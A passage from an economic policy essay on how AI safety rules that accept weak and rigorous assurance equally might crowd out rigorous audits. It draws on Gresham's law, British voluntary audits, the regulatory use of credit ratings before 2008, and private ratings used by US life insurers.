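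Selgin replies that the examples don't contradict Gresham's law, because it applies only when people face penalties for valuing the coins differently. Californians could discount the paper dollars of the Civil War era because local authorities refused to enforce the federal law that made them legal tender. Selgin argues that legal penalties are what usually block the premium, while Rolnick and Weber blame inconvenience. On either account, good money disappears when the law fixes the same value for both kinds and people have no practical way to pay more for the better one.

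AI rules that accept weak and rigorous evidence equally meet the first half of this condition, even if the regulator's officials know which evidence is rigorous. They may not meet the second half, because none of the European or American rules described above stops customers from paying more for a product with more rigorous assurance or punishes them for discounting a certificate. C's customers are therefore in much the same position as the Californians, and Gresham's law in its strict form would not apply to them.

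The trouble of telling good assurance from bad could stop them. An earlier version of the paper, Rolnick and Weber's *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy* (1983), found that undervalued large coins usually circulated at a premium, while small ones tended to disappear because haggling over a fraction of a penny is not worth the effort. AI contracts may follow the same pattern. A bank spending $50 million on an AI system can afford an expert to read the audit and ask what the auditors could see, while a dentist paying $50 a month for a chatbot will at most look for a badge. If the pattern holds, C's premium is likely to survive among its largest customers and disappear among the rest, and whether C keeps buying rigour will depend on how much of the $4 million comes from each group.

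### Can customers recognise better evidence?

C could make the comparison easier by publishing its auditors' methods and findings. Economists have an optimistic theory of such disclosure, called unravelling. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best one publishes its proof. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stayed silent, which gives the next-best one a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst stay silent. If the theory held here, buyers would take A and B's silence as a sign of lower quality, and C would keep its premium.

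In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out that the process often stops partway in practice because sellers publish flattering results, bury bad ones or make the facts hard to follow. AI assurance has all of these problems. Redactions in published audit reports add another, because outsiders can't tell whether a missing paragraph protects a trade secret or hides a shallow test.

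Their experiment tested how much a little information helps. Over repeated rounds, participants decided whether to do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. The researchers varied the share of lemons and what participants could see about a system's quality. Some saw nothing, while others saw its accuracy score, which was an incomplete measure because the quality of its training data also mattered.

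Participants who saw no information about the systems used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned slowly. They kept using bad systems, whereas buyers in Akerlof's car market walk away. Participants who saw the accuracy score avoided most of the lemons. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, although it shrank when lemons dominated the market. A group that saw both measures still delegated only about 58% of its decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than if it had always delegated.

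The experiment was about the quality of AI systems, whereas C needs customers to recognise the quality of an audit, which is harder to express as one number. The researchers also fixed the systems' quality themselves, so sellers could not respond by improving a product or gaming the score. Still, the results suggest that C's customers might not need to read a whole report. A short, honest indication of how deeply the auditors investigated, such as an assurance level, could preserve a good part of the premium.

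### What British companies did when audits became optional

A change in British company law gives some evidence of how a universal requirement affects the reward for wanting scrutiny. Small private companies had to have their accounts audited in 2003 but could choose whether to in 2004. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, compared companies before and after the change. Of the 5,139 companies in the sample, 3,440 (67%) kept their audits and 1,699 dropped them.

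Credit ratings improved for the companies that kept their audits, even after Lennox and Pittman controlled for changes in the economy and in the companies' size and performance. These companies were audited in both years, so lenders learned only that they had chosen to be. When the law required audits, lenders couldn't tell which companies wanted one. Ratings fell for the companies that dropped their audits. They lost the assurance an audit provides and also revealed that they didn't want it.

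Something similar happens to C's customers in the example. A requirement that everyone meets makes it harder for a careful company to stand out, so part of v disappears. The difference is that the British law hid whether a company wanted an audit at all, while equal acceptance hides how deep the audit went.

In 2003, while the law still required every company to have an audit, the companies that would later drop theirs paid an average of £4,270, according to ISCA. The companies that would keep theirs paid £5,680, a third more, and a significant difference remained after controlling for company size and choice of audit firm. The companies that later dropped their audits seem to have bought the cheapest one that would satisfy the law, just as A and B do, but the law did not reduce the other companies' spending to the same level. Fees are only a rough guide to rigour, and the study did not measure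 how many errors the auditors found, so it can't show whether the other companies would have bought deeper audits without the mandate.

### The case for a cheap mandate

The same figures can be used to defend weak requirements. In 2003, 1,699 British companies had audits that they gave up as soon as they could. Their audits may have been basic, but a basic audit can catch crude errors, and these companies would otherwise have had none. An AI safety mandate that is cheap to meet would similarly bring evidence from developers that now offer little or none.

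Whether this outweighs any crowding out depends on how weak the weak evidence is. Suppose A, B and C each have one serious fault, and only C had an outside assessment before the law, a rigorous one. A rigorous assessment has a 90% chance of finding and reporting a fault, and a weak one has a 20% chance. The expected number of faults found before the law is therefore 0.9. If the law leads A and B to get weak assessments and C keeps its rigorous one, the expected number rises to 1.3. If C also switches to a weak assessment, it falls to 0.6. If weak assessments had a 30% chance of finding a fault, three of them would match the original 0.9, and at 40% they would find more faults than before the law, even though C had switched. But this comparison counts all faults equally, which overstates the law's benefit if C builds the most capable model and its faults could do the most damage.

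A developer will also buy rigorous assurance if v is high enough. If finding faults were worth $5 million to C instead of $2 million, C would buy the deep investigation even if every customer lost interest. Some AI companies seem to value deep scrutiny for its own sake. The four that gave METR access to their internal models did so although no law gave them extra credit for it.

Weak rules can also help prepare for stronger ones. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a 2026 essay, supports modest rules partly for this reason, although its author would prefer a global ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe. A standards body could define good practice and settle who will oversee AI companies if later laws require it. Required tests could reveal alarming behaviour that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Steady demand for basic audits would let assurance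 firms train staff and develop methods that they could later use for deeper work.

But the deeper work may not follow. The essay reviews evidence on whether weak regulation leads to strong regulation and includes examples on both sides. The most rigorous relevant research it cites is a 1983 meta-analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one, and the results were mixed. Politicians may decide that the existing rules are enough, and an audit industry that makes its money from cheap certificates could lobby to keep them. The essay also describes a risk that applies directly to Illinois, which is that a company required to publish and follow a safety framework may write a weak one so that it has little to obey.

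### A model in which weak safety rules reduce safety

In a game-theory model from Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, a weak rule can even leave a product less safe than no rule would. PNAS published the model in July 2026, and the news site Gizmodo covered it (Yildirim, 2026). The details here come from an earlier version, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025).

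A general-purpose developer makes a model and decides how much to invest in its safety and performance. A specialist firm then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and can invest further in both. The two firms share the revenue from the finished product, which rises with safety and performance, but each pays for its own investment. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose model, the finished product or both.

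In the paper's basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two firms split equally. Adding safety costs a firm the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. The developer earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, so its profit from safety is 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, and puts that duty on the specialist alone. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the developer invests nothing. It would still collect half the revenue from a safety level of 0.4, which is 0.2. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned by investing, so it stops investing. The specialist does all the work to reach 0.4 and goes no further, so the rule lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

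Gizmodo's headline is broader than this result. With the same numbers, a minimum of 0.3 changes nothing, because the developer would earn only 0.15 by leaving the work to the specialist. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety to 0.6, though the specialist bears the whole cost. A rule that binds both firms works better still. If the developer must reach 0.3 and the finished product 0.6, each firm adds 0.3 and earns 0.21 from safety, more than either earned without regulation. Each would have invested that much if it could have trusted the other to do the same, and the rule provides that assurance. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever costs have this quadratic form and both firms would have invested in safety and performance without regulation.

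Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law or establish whether governments should use audits, liability or taxes. It also covers effort to make products safe, not evidence that they are safe. The firms in the model know exactly how safe the product is and earn more when it is safer, so they don't need an auditor, and no customer mistakes a weak certificate for a strong one. The model resembles C's case in that a minimum the firms already meet can still change what they choose to do.

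A similar shift could happen with evidence. The maker of a general-purpose model might test it less if every company building on it needed its own certificate. That would be a different problem from crowding out by equal acceptance, and the Illinois audit duty is unlikely to cause it because the duty falls on the frontier developers themselves. In the model, a minimum that applies only to the general-purpose developer never backfires.

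## How regulatory use of credit ratings weakens the incentive to investigate

A credit rating is a private company's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, expressed as a letter grade. On Standard & Poor's scale, AAA is the safest grade and BBB− is the lowest "investment grade". Anything lower is "speculative", or junk. Moody's uses slightly different letters, such as Aaa and Baa. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, trace the business to John Moody, who in 1909 began selling American investors a book that summarized each railway's finances with a single symbol. A century later, Moody's and Standard & Poor's each had about 40% of the market, and a third agency, Fitch, had about 15%.

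Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the books the agencies published them in. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging borrowers instead, partly because photocopiers let investors read the books without paying. The fee for rating a $200 million, ten-year bond is roughly $80,000 to $100,000.

Regulators started relying on ratings in the 1930s. From 1936, national banks in the United States could buy only bonds that at least two rating manuals classed as investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that brokers had to hold to the ratings of their bonds, and counted only ratings from agencies it recognised. Rules for money market funds, insurers and international banks also relied on ratings. By the 2000s, a bank had to hold five times as much in reserve against a BBB+ security as against an AAA one.

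A supervisor who looks only at the letter rating gives the same regulatory credit to an AAA based on months of analysis and an AAA based on none. Economists have had decades to study the effects of this equal acceptance.

### Reputation or regulatory license

The traditional view is that reputation keeps rating agencies honest. Borrowers pay Moody's because investors trust its ratings, and a run of inaccurate ratings would destroy that trust and the income it brings. Jeon and Lovo point out that this works only if an agency's reputation is worth more than what it could earn by selling false certificates.

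In 1999 the law professor Frank Partnoy argued instead that agencies sell "regulatory licenses". A bank that buys an AAA bond can hold less capital, so it accepts a lower interest rate. This saves the borrower money, so the borrower will pay an agency for the grade whether or not it is accurate. On this view an agency can keep its customers after losing its reputation, as long as regulators still recognise it. Competition makes this worse, because every recognised agency sells the same license and being lenient is the easiest way to win business.

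The aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis gives the license view some support because, as Jeon and Lovo observe, the major agencies remained very powerful even after losing their reputations. They think both views contain some truth, and an economic model from the same period shows how the two can be compatible.

### How a bonus for top grades changes the agency's choice

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models a rating agency that decides how hard to investigate and whether to report honestly. The December 2010 version sets out the full model, in which each borrower needs money for a project. Good borrowers' projects are worth more than they cost, bad borrowers' projects are worth less, and investors can't tell the two types apart. The average project loses money, so investors won't buy bonds from unrated borrowers.

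The agency can investigate each borrower and receive a private signal, good or bad. If it makes no effort, the signal is wrong half the time. More effort lowers the error rate, but each improvement costs more than the last. The agency then publishes a grade of A or B, which need not match the signal, and collects a fee only if the borrower raises the money. It can't charge too much, because good borrowers have other ways to raise funds.

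Investors in the model are rational and know how the agency behaves. If the agency gives A grades to borrowers with bad signals, investors expect more defaults among A-rated bonds and demand higher interest on all of them. The agency then has to cut its fee to keep the good borrowers, and loses more from the cut than it gains from the extra customers. So without regulation, the agency does best by investigating and reporting truthfully, even though the borrowers pay it.

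Opp and colleagues then add a rule that makes each A-rated bond worth a little more to investors, whatever its risk. The agency can capture this extra value, the regulatory bonus, on every A it awards by raising its fee.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, half of 100 borrowers are good and half are bad. Each good borrower rated A adds 0.10 to the agency's income, and each bad one rated A subtracts 0.20 by forcing down the fee. The signal is wrong 10% of the time, and investigating costs 0.01 per borrower.

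An agency that investigates 100 borrowers, half of them good, gives an A to 45 good ones and, by mistake, to 5 bad ones. It earns 4.5 from the good borrowers, loses 1 on the bad ones and spends 1 on investigating, for a profit of 2.5. If it gave everyone an A without investigating, it would earn 5 from the good borrowers and lose 10 on the bad ones, for a net loss of 5. But it would also issue 100 top grades instead of 50, so a regulatory bonus for each top grade would add twice as much to its earnings as it would if the agency investigated.

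| Bonus per A grade | Profit from investigating (cost 0.01 each) | Profit from investigating (cost 0.02 each) | Profit from giving everyone an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −5 |
| 0.10 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0.13 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.18 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 13 |

At a bonus of 0.15 the two policies are equally profitable, and above it the agency stops investigating. At 0.15, a bad borrower still costs the agency 0.05, so it would rather exclude bad borrowers. Investigating excludes 45 of them, saving 2.25. But it also turns away five good borrowers by mistake, each now worth 0.25, and costs 1 to carry out, so the total cost is also 2.25.

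The example holds the agency's effort fixed, while in the full model the agency chooses it. This simplification makes no difference when there are equal numbers of good and bad borrowers, because the bonus then doesn't affect how hard an honest agency works.

Above the threshold, the agency gives every bond an A. Investors know this, so they are not deceived, but they also learn nothing about a bond from its rating. They still accept lower interest because the rule rewards them for holding A-rated bonds, and the resulting harm is that bad projects get funded.

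In the previous section's example, the size of the regulatory credit did not affect which assurance developers bought, because both kinds were certain to earn it. But a rigorous assessor sometimes refuses to pass a product, which loses the developer the credit. The more the credit is worth, the more a developer risks by hiring a rigorous assessor. The rating agency in this model stops investigating even though its investors understand exactly what they are buying, whereas C switched to weak assurance only because its customers stopped reading reports.

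### Below the threshold

A small bonus leads the agency to award more A grades while still grading honestly, but its effort can rise or fall depending on the borrowers. If most are good, a careless agency wrongly rejects many of them, so the agency works harder because better information leads to more A grades. If most are bad, better information mainly exposes more bad borrowers, so the agency works less.

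Opp and colleagues plot a case in which 70% of borrowers are good. On a scale where 1 means perfect information, their figures imply that effort rises from about 0.44 with no bonus to about 0.53 just below the threshold, then drops to zero. A regulator who gradually increased the bonus would see ratings improve until it reached the threshold, when they would become worthless.

The effect of a bonus also depends on the kind of mistake an investigation makes. If the investigation passes every good borrower and some bad ones, more effort can only reduce the number of passes, so any bonus weakens the incentive to investigate. A bonus below the threshold strengthens that incentive if the investigation instead fails every bad borrower and some good ones. AI safety tests often resemble the first case, because a hurried evaluator is more likely to miss a dangerous capability than to report one that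 doesn't exist.

Reputation can also keep the agency honest in the model. The agency could promise to investigate and then not do so, but investors would notice when defaults exceeded its forecasts and would stop trusting it. In the worked example without a bonus, the agency brings in 3.5 and spends 1 on investigating. It stays honest as long as it values a unit of next year's income at more than about 0.29 of a unit today, which is the ratio of its costs to its revenue. When the bonus is above the threshold, reputation no longer has this effect, because the agency hasn't promised to investigate and investors already expect its grades to be uninformative. Opp and colleagues note that the regulator could still restore the incentive by threatening to withdraw the agency's recognition.

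This discipline may be weaker in AI assurance from the start. In the model, investors refuse to lend without a rating, whereas customers already buy AI products that no outsider has certified. Rating agencies also rate thousands of bonds, some of which default every year, so investors can check an agency's record much sooner than customers can discover that an AI auditor missed a rare fault.

### Why complex products give way first

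In the example, doubling the cost of investigation from 0.01 to 0.02 per borrower lowers the threshold from 0.15 to 0.13. If the rule gives every A grade a bonus of 0.14, an agency will investigate a product honestly when doing so costs 0.01 per borrower, but will give it an A without investigating when the cost is 0.02.

Opp and colleagues use this to explain why the same agencies could be strict about ordinary corporate bonds and lax about new, complicated securities. The agencies had rated corporate bonds for a century and had already paid for most of the expertise, but evaluating the new securities required different skills. The rules worked tolerably well until securities that were expensive to assess became common, which would also explain why regulators saw little wrong for so long.

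The result depends on a rule based only on a security's rating and not its type, a condition Opp and colleagues call crucial. Bank regulators treated an AAA corporate bond and an AAA slice of a complicated mortgage product identically. If regulators had set the bonus at 0.14 for the product that was cheaper to investigate and 0.12 for the costlier one, the agency in the example would have investigated both.

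Some products may cost so much to evaluate that no honest rating business could exist. If investigation cost 0.10 per borrower, an honest agency would lose money without a bonus, because its grades would bring in only 0.035 per borrower. But with any bonus above 0.05, an agency could profit by giving everyone an A without investigating. The rule would then create a market for ratings of products that no agency could afford to investigate.

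An AI law that gives one certificate to every kind of system would have the same weakness. A full investigation of a frontier system costs far more than a check of a narrow hiring tool, so if both earned equally valuable credit, the model predicts that assurers would stop investigating frontier systems first. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that governments make AI developers buy oversight from competing private regulators, which are much like IVOs, and treat the rating agencies' part in the 2008 crisis as a warning. These regulators would have the same reason as rating agencies to sell easy approvals, so government supervisors would have to examine the quality of their investigations.

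### Did regulation affect ratings in practice?

The license view is right only if the regulatory label is worth money. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, tested this using the SEC's decision in February 2003 to recognise a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service. After the decision, bond yields moved in the direction Dominion's ratings implied. A Dominion rating one notch higher was associated with a 0.39 percentage point fall in a company's cost of borrowing. On a $200 million bond, that would be $780,000 a year, many times the one-off fee for a rating.

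Recognition affected yields mainly for companies that Dominion rated higher than the other agencies did. This fits the license view better, since a higher rating is useful to regulated investors even if they learn nothing from it. If recognition had simply made investors trust Dominion more, its unfavourable ratings should have moved yields too. The study does not show that Dominion's ratings became less accurate.

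Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, tested whether credit ratings became less accurate after the SEC's 1975 rules. They compared companies that had a Moody's rating at the end of May 1975 with companies that Moody's rated between July 1975 and December 1978, and tracked defaults in both groups through 1987. Among companies with the same grade, those rated after the rules were more likely to default. The difference was larger for small companies, whose failures would do less damage to Moody's reputation. The published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, reports that companies first rated Baa after the rules were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade.

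Behr and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. They used Moody's because it had started charging borrowers in 1970, well before the rules, and they found no similar effect when they repeated the test using other years as the start of the rules. But the 1975 decision both increased regulators' reliance on ratings and protected the recognised agencies from new competitors, so the study can't separate the two effects. The groups may also have differed in ways that the grade did not capture, because the companies in the earlier group had already survived the recession of the early 1970s.

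Evidence on competition is mixed. Jeon and Lovo report that Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became higher and less informative after Fitch became a serious competitor. This is the race to the bottom that the license view predicts. But Standard & Poor's applied stricter standards than A. M. Best when it began rating insurance companies, a market where A. M. Best had been the only agency. A new agency may need to prove itself to investors before its good ratings are worth much, in which case competition and reputation can work together.

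### The AAA grades that failed

The most dramatic failures involved structured securities. A bank makes one by pooling loans and selling claims on the repayments in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, so the top one can be much safer than the average loan. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools debts from many sources, often including tranches of other pools.

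About 60% of structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. This gap alone does not prove that ratings were inflated, because dividing a pool of risky loans into layers can produce some safe securities. But Moody's later downgraded about 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

Griffin and Tang looked for rating inflation by comparing the sizes of CDOs' AAA tranches with the sizes the rating agency's own model implied. According to Opp and colleagues, the actual tranches were on average 12.1% larger, so a tranche the model put at $500 million would have been about $560 million. The adjustments were largest where the model had allowed the least AAA debt, and CDOs with larger adjustments performed worse afterwards, which makes it hard to argue that the analysts were correcting for something the model had missed. But the agency in Opp and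 colleagues' model stops investigating altogether, while the real agencies had models and overrode them, so these findings fit the prediction about inflated grades better than the prediction about effort.

Stanton and Wallace (2010) studied commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are pools of loans on offices, shops and similar property, using deals from 1996 to 2008. They concluded that inflated ratings were the main cause of that market's collapse, and that financial firms had used those ratings to exploit regulatory rules. Regulators had explicitly changed how they treated these securities in the years before the crisis, which made the incentive to inflate ratings especially strong. The buyers were also sophisticated, so it is unlikely that most of them simply believed the ratings.

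### Naive investors and favourable ratings

Economists have other explanations for the failures. In a model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, agencies inflate ratings because enough investors take them at face value. They inflate more in a boom, when more investors are trusting and a default is less likely to expose a bad rating.

Opp and colleagues object that investor naivety cannot explain why rating agencies were so much stricter with corporate bonds than with structured securities, or how the agencies stayed in business for almost a century. They also note that many of the institutions buying AAA securities also created them, and had seen the agencies' methods up close. AAA structured securities paid higher interest than AAA corporate bonds, which suggests that investors recognised a difference in risk. Still, naive investors may have understood familiar corporate bonds better than new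 mortgage products, and a modest extra return does not show that investors understood how large the risk was. Some were probably fooled, as Opp and colleagues accept.

Skreta and Veldkamp offer another explanation, ratings shopping, in which an issuer asks two agencies for ratings and publishes the better one. Even if each agency is honest, the published ratings are too favourable on average, and investors in their model don't allow for this. The bias is largest for complex securities because agencies disagree about them more.

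Opp and colleagues respond with a study of securities backed by subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with poor credit, and Alt-A mortgages, which fell between subprime and prime. From 2001 to 2007, only 0.3% of these securities had a single published rating, and the rest had ratings from at least two of the three big agencies. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of ratings shopping, in which an issuer publishes only its best rating, but counts of published ratings would not reveal other ways of getting a favorable result. An issuer could have asked all three agencies and dropped the harshest rating. Issuers could also learn the likely result before paying for a final rating, and an agency that feared losing the deal might have softened its grade in advance.

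### Could anyone have justified an AAA?

In *The Debasement of Ratings*, Calomiris distinguishes inflated ratings, which agencies set too high on purpose, from low-quality ratings, which rest on flawed measures of risk. Regulation, naive investors and issuers' shopping for ratings mainly explain inflated ratings. But there is also evidence of low-quality ratings. Fitch's 2007 model assumed that house prices would keep rising, and would have broken down if they fell by 2%. This could have been an honest mistake, but an agency that earns the same fee without further work has little reason to question a convenient assumption.

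Pollanen (2026), in *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, goes further and argues that the available data could not have supported AAA grades on these products, however honest or skilled the agencies were. The argument concerns how well a rating process can separate sound securities from unsound ones. Pollanen measures this by dividing the share of sound securities that get an AAA by the share of unsound ones that do. If p is the proportion of candidates that are sound and r is the reliability that an AAA promises, this ratio must be at least

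r/(1 − r) × (1 − p)/p.

If half the candidate securities are sound and an AAA grade promises 99.99% reliability, the rating process must approve sound securities at about 10,000 times the rate it approves unsound ones. Pollanen estimates that published credit models reach a ratio between 50 and 300 at strict cut-offs, and uses 100 as a benchmark. Given 500 sound and 500 unsound securities, a process with a ratio of 100 could approve all the sound ones and five unsound ones, making its AAA grades about 99% reliable. Perhaps 99% of companies seeking an AAA on ordinary bonds are sound, so a ratio of about 100 is enough for 99.99% reliability, which may explain why the grade worked well for those bonds.

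The formula is correct, but its inputs are open to dispute. Pollanen counts a security as a failure if an agency downgrades it to speculative grade within five years, even if investors eventually get all their money back. The assumption that at most half the candidates were sound comes from a nationwide housing collapse, when many securities failed together. An agency in 2005 would have had to weigh that outcome against many milder ones. If it had reasonably expected 99% of candidates to survive, the required ratio would have been about 100 there too.

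The same method casts doubt on today's collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), layered pools of company loans. Pollanen estimates that they need a ratio about 150 to 300 times higher than the data can support, yet no AAA CLO tranche has ever lost principal. Pollanen replies that much of this record comes from good years, and that in early 2009 the loans were worth less than even the AAA tranches they backed. This is a good reason to be cautious about relying on the record, but it doesn't establish that the ratings were wrong.

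As Pollanen acknowledges, agencies could also have got round the limit by insisting on thicker lower tranches to absorb losses, which would have made the top tranche easier to certify. Griffin and Tang found that an agency had instead allowed larger AAA tranches than its own model implied. An agency that lacked the evidence for an AAA could also have refused to give one. Pollanen may explain why the grades were unreliable, but the regulatory bonus helps explain why anyone wanted to buy them. An AI certificate could have the same problem if a law rewarded developers for a safety claim that no existing test could support.

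### What happened when Congress cut the bonus

In 2010 Congress tried to reduce the regulatory value of ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and made it easier to sue or penalise rating agencies for careless work. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that regulators thwarted the reforms. The reforms still provide a useful test of the bonus explanation because they took effect unevenly.

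In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam studied 1,180 rating events for American corporate bonds between January 2003 and May 2014. They measured how far a bond's price fell when an agency downgraded it, reasoning that a downgrade moves the price more if investors learn something new from it. They classed a bond as complex if its issuer was a financial company or had many lines of business or locations.

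Downgrades of simple bonds moved prices by an extra 0.71% to 1.11% after the Act compared with the years before the crisis, depending on the measure of complexity. The effect of downgrades on complex bond prices did not change significantly. In Opp and colleagues' model, a modest cut in the bonus can produce this result by making investigation worthwhile for products that are cheap to assess while leaving it unprofitable for the rest. Earlier studies that did not separate simple from complex bonds disagreed about whether the Act made ratings more or less informative.

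The greater threat of lawsuits could also have improved the ratings. To separate the two causes, Jankowitsch and colleagues looked at who owned the bonds. The agencies faced the new liability regardless of who owned them, but insurance companies and mutual funds still used ratings to set capital charges or decide what they could buy. If the regulatory benefit of a high rating mattered, ratings should have improved less on bonds that these investors held in large amounts. Ratings did improve mainly on bonds that insurers and mutual funds held in small amounts.

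## What happened when US life insurers turned to private credit ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act took credit ratings out of federal rules, but states regulate insurers, and state capital rules still depend on ratings. Life insurers collect money decades before they pay it out in claims and annuities, and they keep most of it in bonds in the meantime. An insurer's capital charge on each bond depends on the bond's rating. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, sets the scale of charges.

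A private letter rating is one that an agency sends only to the borrower or to a small group of investors. This can make sense for a company that borrows from three insurers, since it has little use for a public rating and may not want its finances discussed in public. But outsiders can't easily compare an agency's private grades with later losses, so the agency has less reputational reason to be careful. Three smaller agencies, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones, issue most of the private ratings that life insurers use.

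The capital rule treats a private rating from a small agency the same as a public rating from Moody's. The NAIC accepts ratings from any agency that has registered with the SEC and applied to the NAIC. It has no other criteria for accepting an agency's ratings, "meaning regulators are relying on them with no oversight", according to a briefing by its own staff, *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026). Private ratings are therefore a close test of what happens when regulators accept weak and rigorous evidence equally. Many companies have some bonds with public ratings and others with private ones, so researchers can compare the two kinds of rating for the same borrower.

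### From six capital classes to twenty

Each step on a rating scale, such as from A to A−, is called a notch. Until 2021 the NAIC grouped ratings into six classes and set one charge for each class. It then split the six classes into twenty.

| Rating | Capital for $100 million of bonds, old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $390,000 | $160,000 |
| A− | $390,000 | $1,020,000 |
| BBB | $1,260,000 | About $1,500,000 |
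| BBB− | $1,260,000 | $2,170,000 |

Under the old scale, an insurer could buy an A− bond, earn its higher interest and hold no more capital than for an AAA bond. Many insurers did this, so their holdings tended to be near the bottom of each class. The new scale required more capital for lower-rated bonds within a class, and S&P estimated that it would raise the industry's total capital charge on bonds from $8.8 billion to $15.8 billion.

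The new scale also changed how much capital a generous rating saves an insurer. Raising a bond from BBB− to BBB used to save nothing and now saves about $670,000 per $100 million. Raising one from BBB+ to A−, which crossed a class boundary on the old scale, used to save $870,000 and now saves less than $500,000. But the number of boundaries at which a better grade saves capital has risen from five to nineteen, so an agency that is generous by a notch or two can now save an insurer capital on almost any bond.

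### Which insurers bought more privately rated bonds

Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, used the reform to test whether capital rules push insurers towards private ratings. Their data cover 772 life insurers and about 285,000 bonds from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024. For each insurer, they calculated how much the new scale would change the average capital charge on the bonds it held at the end of 2020. An insurer with many A− bonds was highly exposed to the reform, while one with many AAA bonds might even gain from it.

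The study then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. If private ratings grew by three percentage points at exposed insurers and by two at the rest, the estimated effect of the reform would be one point. Anything that affected all insurers equally, such as private credit becoming more popular, would not change the estimate.

Insurers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher raised the privately rated share of their bonds by an extra 0.77 percentage points, about half the average starting share of 1.57%. After three years, the extra increase had reached 74% of that starting share. The effect was almost four times as large among insurers with below-median spare capital. This is what one would expect if they were trying to save capital, though the statistical evidence for the difference is fairly weak.

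Insurers with high exposure already tended to seek extra interest within each class, so they might have moved into private credit even without the reform. The two groups did not differ significantly in the year before the reform, which is reassuring, but a year is a short period. In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that large exposed insurers were buying more privately rated bonds as early as 2018, after the NAIC proposed new charges in 2017. If these insurers were preparing for the reform, Gschossmann and colleagues' baseline already includes part of the response, and their estimate is probably too low.

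Either way, the reform accounts for only a modest part of the boom. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024 the reform had added $33.3 billion to demand for bonds that were both privately rated and privately placed (sold directly to a few investors). At that point, life insurers held about $418 billion of privately rated bonds in total.

Only about 0.1% of publicly rated bonds switched to private ratings in a typical year, so the change came mostly from insurers' new purchases. Companies whose existing bonds were held largely by exposed insurers also became about 14% more likely to issue privately placed debt in a given quarter. The study shows that money moved towards the less transparent label after the capital rule changed, but it can't show crowding out because it doesn't measure how much work the agencies did on public ratings.

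### Were the private ratings too generous?

Gschossmann and colleagues compared privately and publicly rated bonds from the same company at the same time, allowing for differences in maturity, collateral and other terms. The privately rated bond had a capital charge 1.9 percentage points lower, or $1.9 million less capital on $100 million of bonds. The gap was similar, at about 1.8 points, when individual bonds switched between the two kinds of rating. A simple comparison of averages hides this gap, because riskier companies tend to use private ratings and privately rated bonds therefore have higher capital charges on average.

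These averages include junk bonds, whose capital charges are much higher and vary more. One set of estimates put the gap at 1.0 and 1.1 points in the two safest of the old classes. The study estimates that private ratings save the industry $7.3 billion to $8.1 billion in capital charges, but it applies the overall average to every privately rated bond. Most of these bonds are investment grade, so the true saving could be smaller.

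A company's privately rated bond might also really be safer than its public one, in ways the researchers could not see. If so, investors should accept a lower yield on it. Gschossmann and colleagues found no significant difference in yield between a company's private and public bonds, which suggests that investors saw the risks as similar. But the estimate is imprecise, and is consistent with the private bond's yield being anywhere from about one percentage point lower to 0.3 points higher. Private bonds are also usually harder to sell, so investors want extra interest on them, which could hide a real difference in safety.

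Comparing bonds with the same rating instead of the same issuer gives a very different result. Privately rated bonds paid 0.95 percentage points more than publicly rated ones, slightly more than the usual gap between BBB bonds and BB bonds, which are junk.

All this weakened the reform. On paper, the more exposed half of insurers cut the average capital charge on their bonds by about 0.115 percentage points between 2020 and 2024, measured on the new scale throughout. Gschossmann and colleagues then corrected the private ratings in seven ways, from a flat two-notch downgrade to adjustments based on their own estimates. On average, the corrections roughly halved the improvement, to about 0.06 points. In their regressions, the corrections removed between 27% and 54% of the reform's apparent effect, and the remainder was no longer statistically significant. The range is wide because nobody knows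 the correct rating for each bond.

### Investors noticed the difference and the capital rule ignored it

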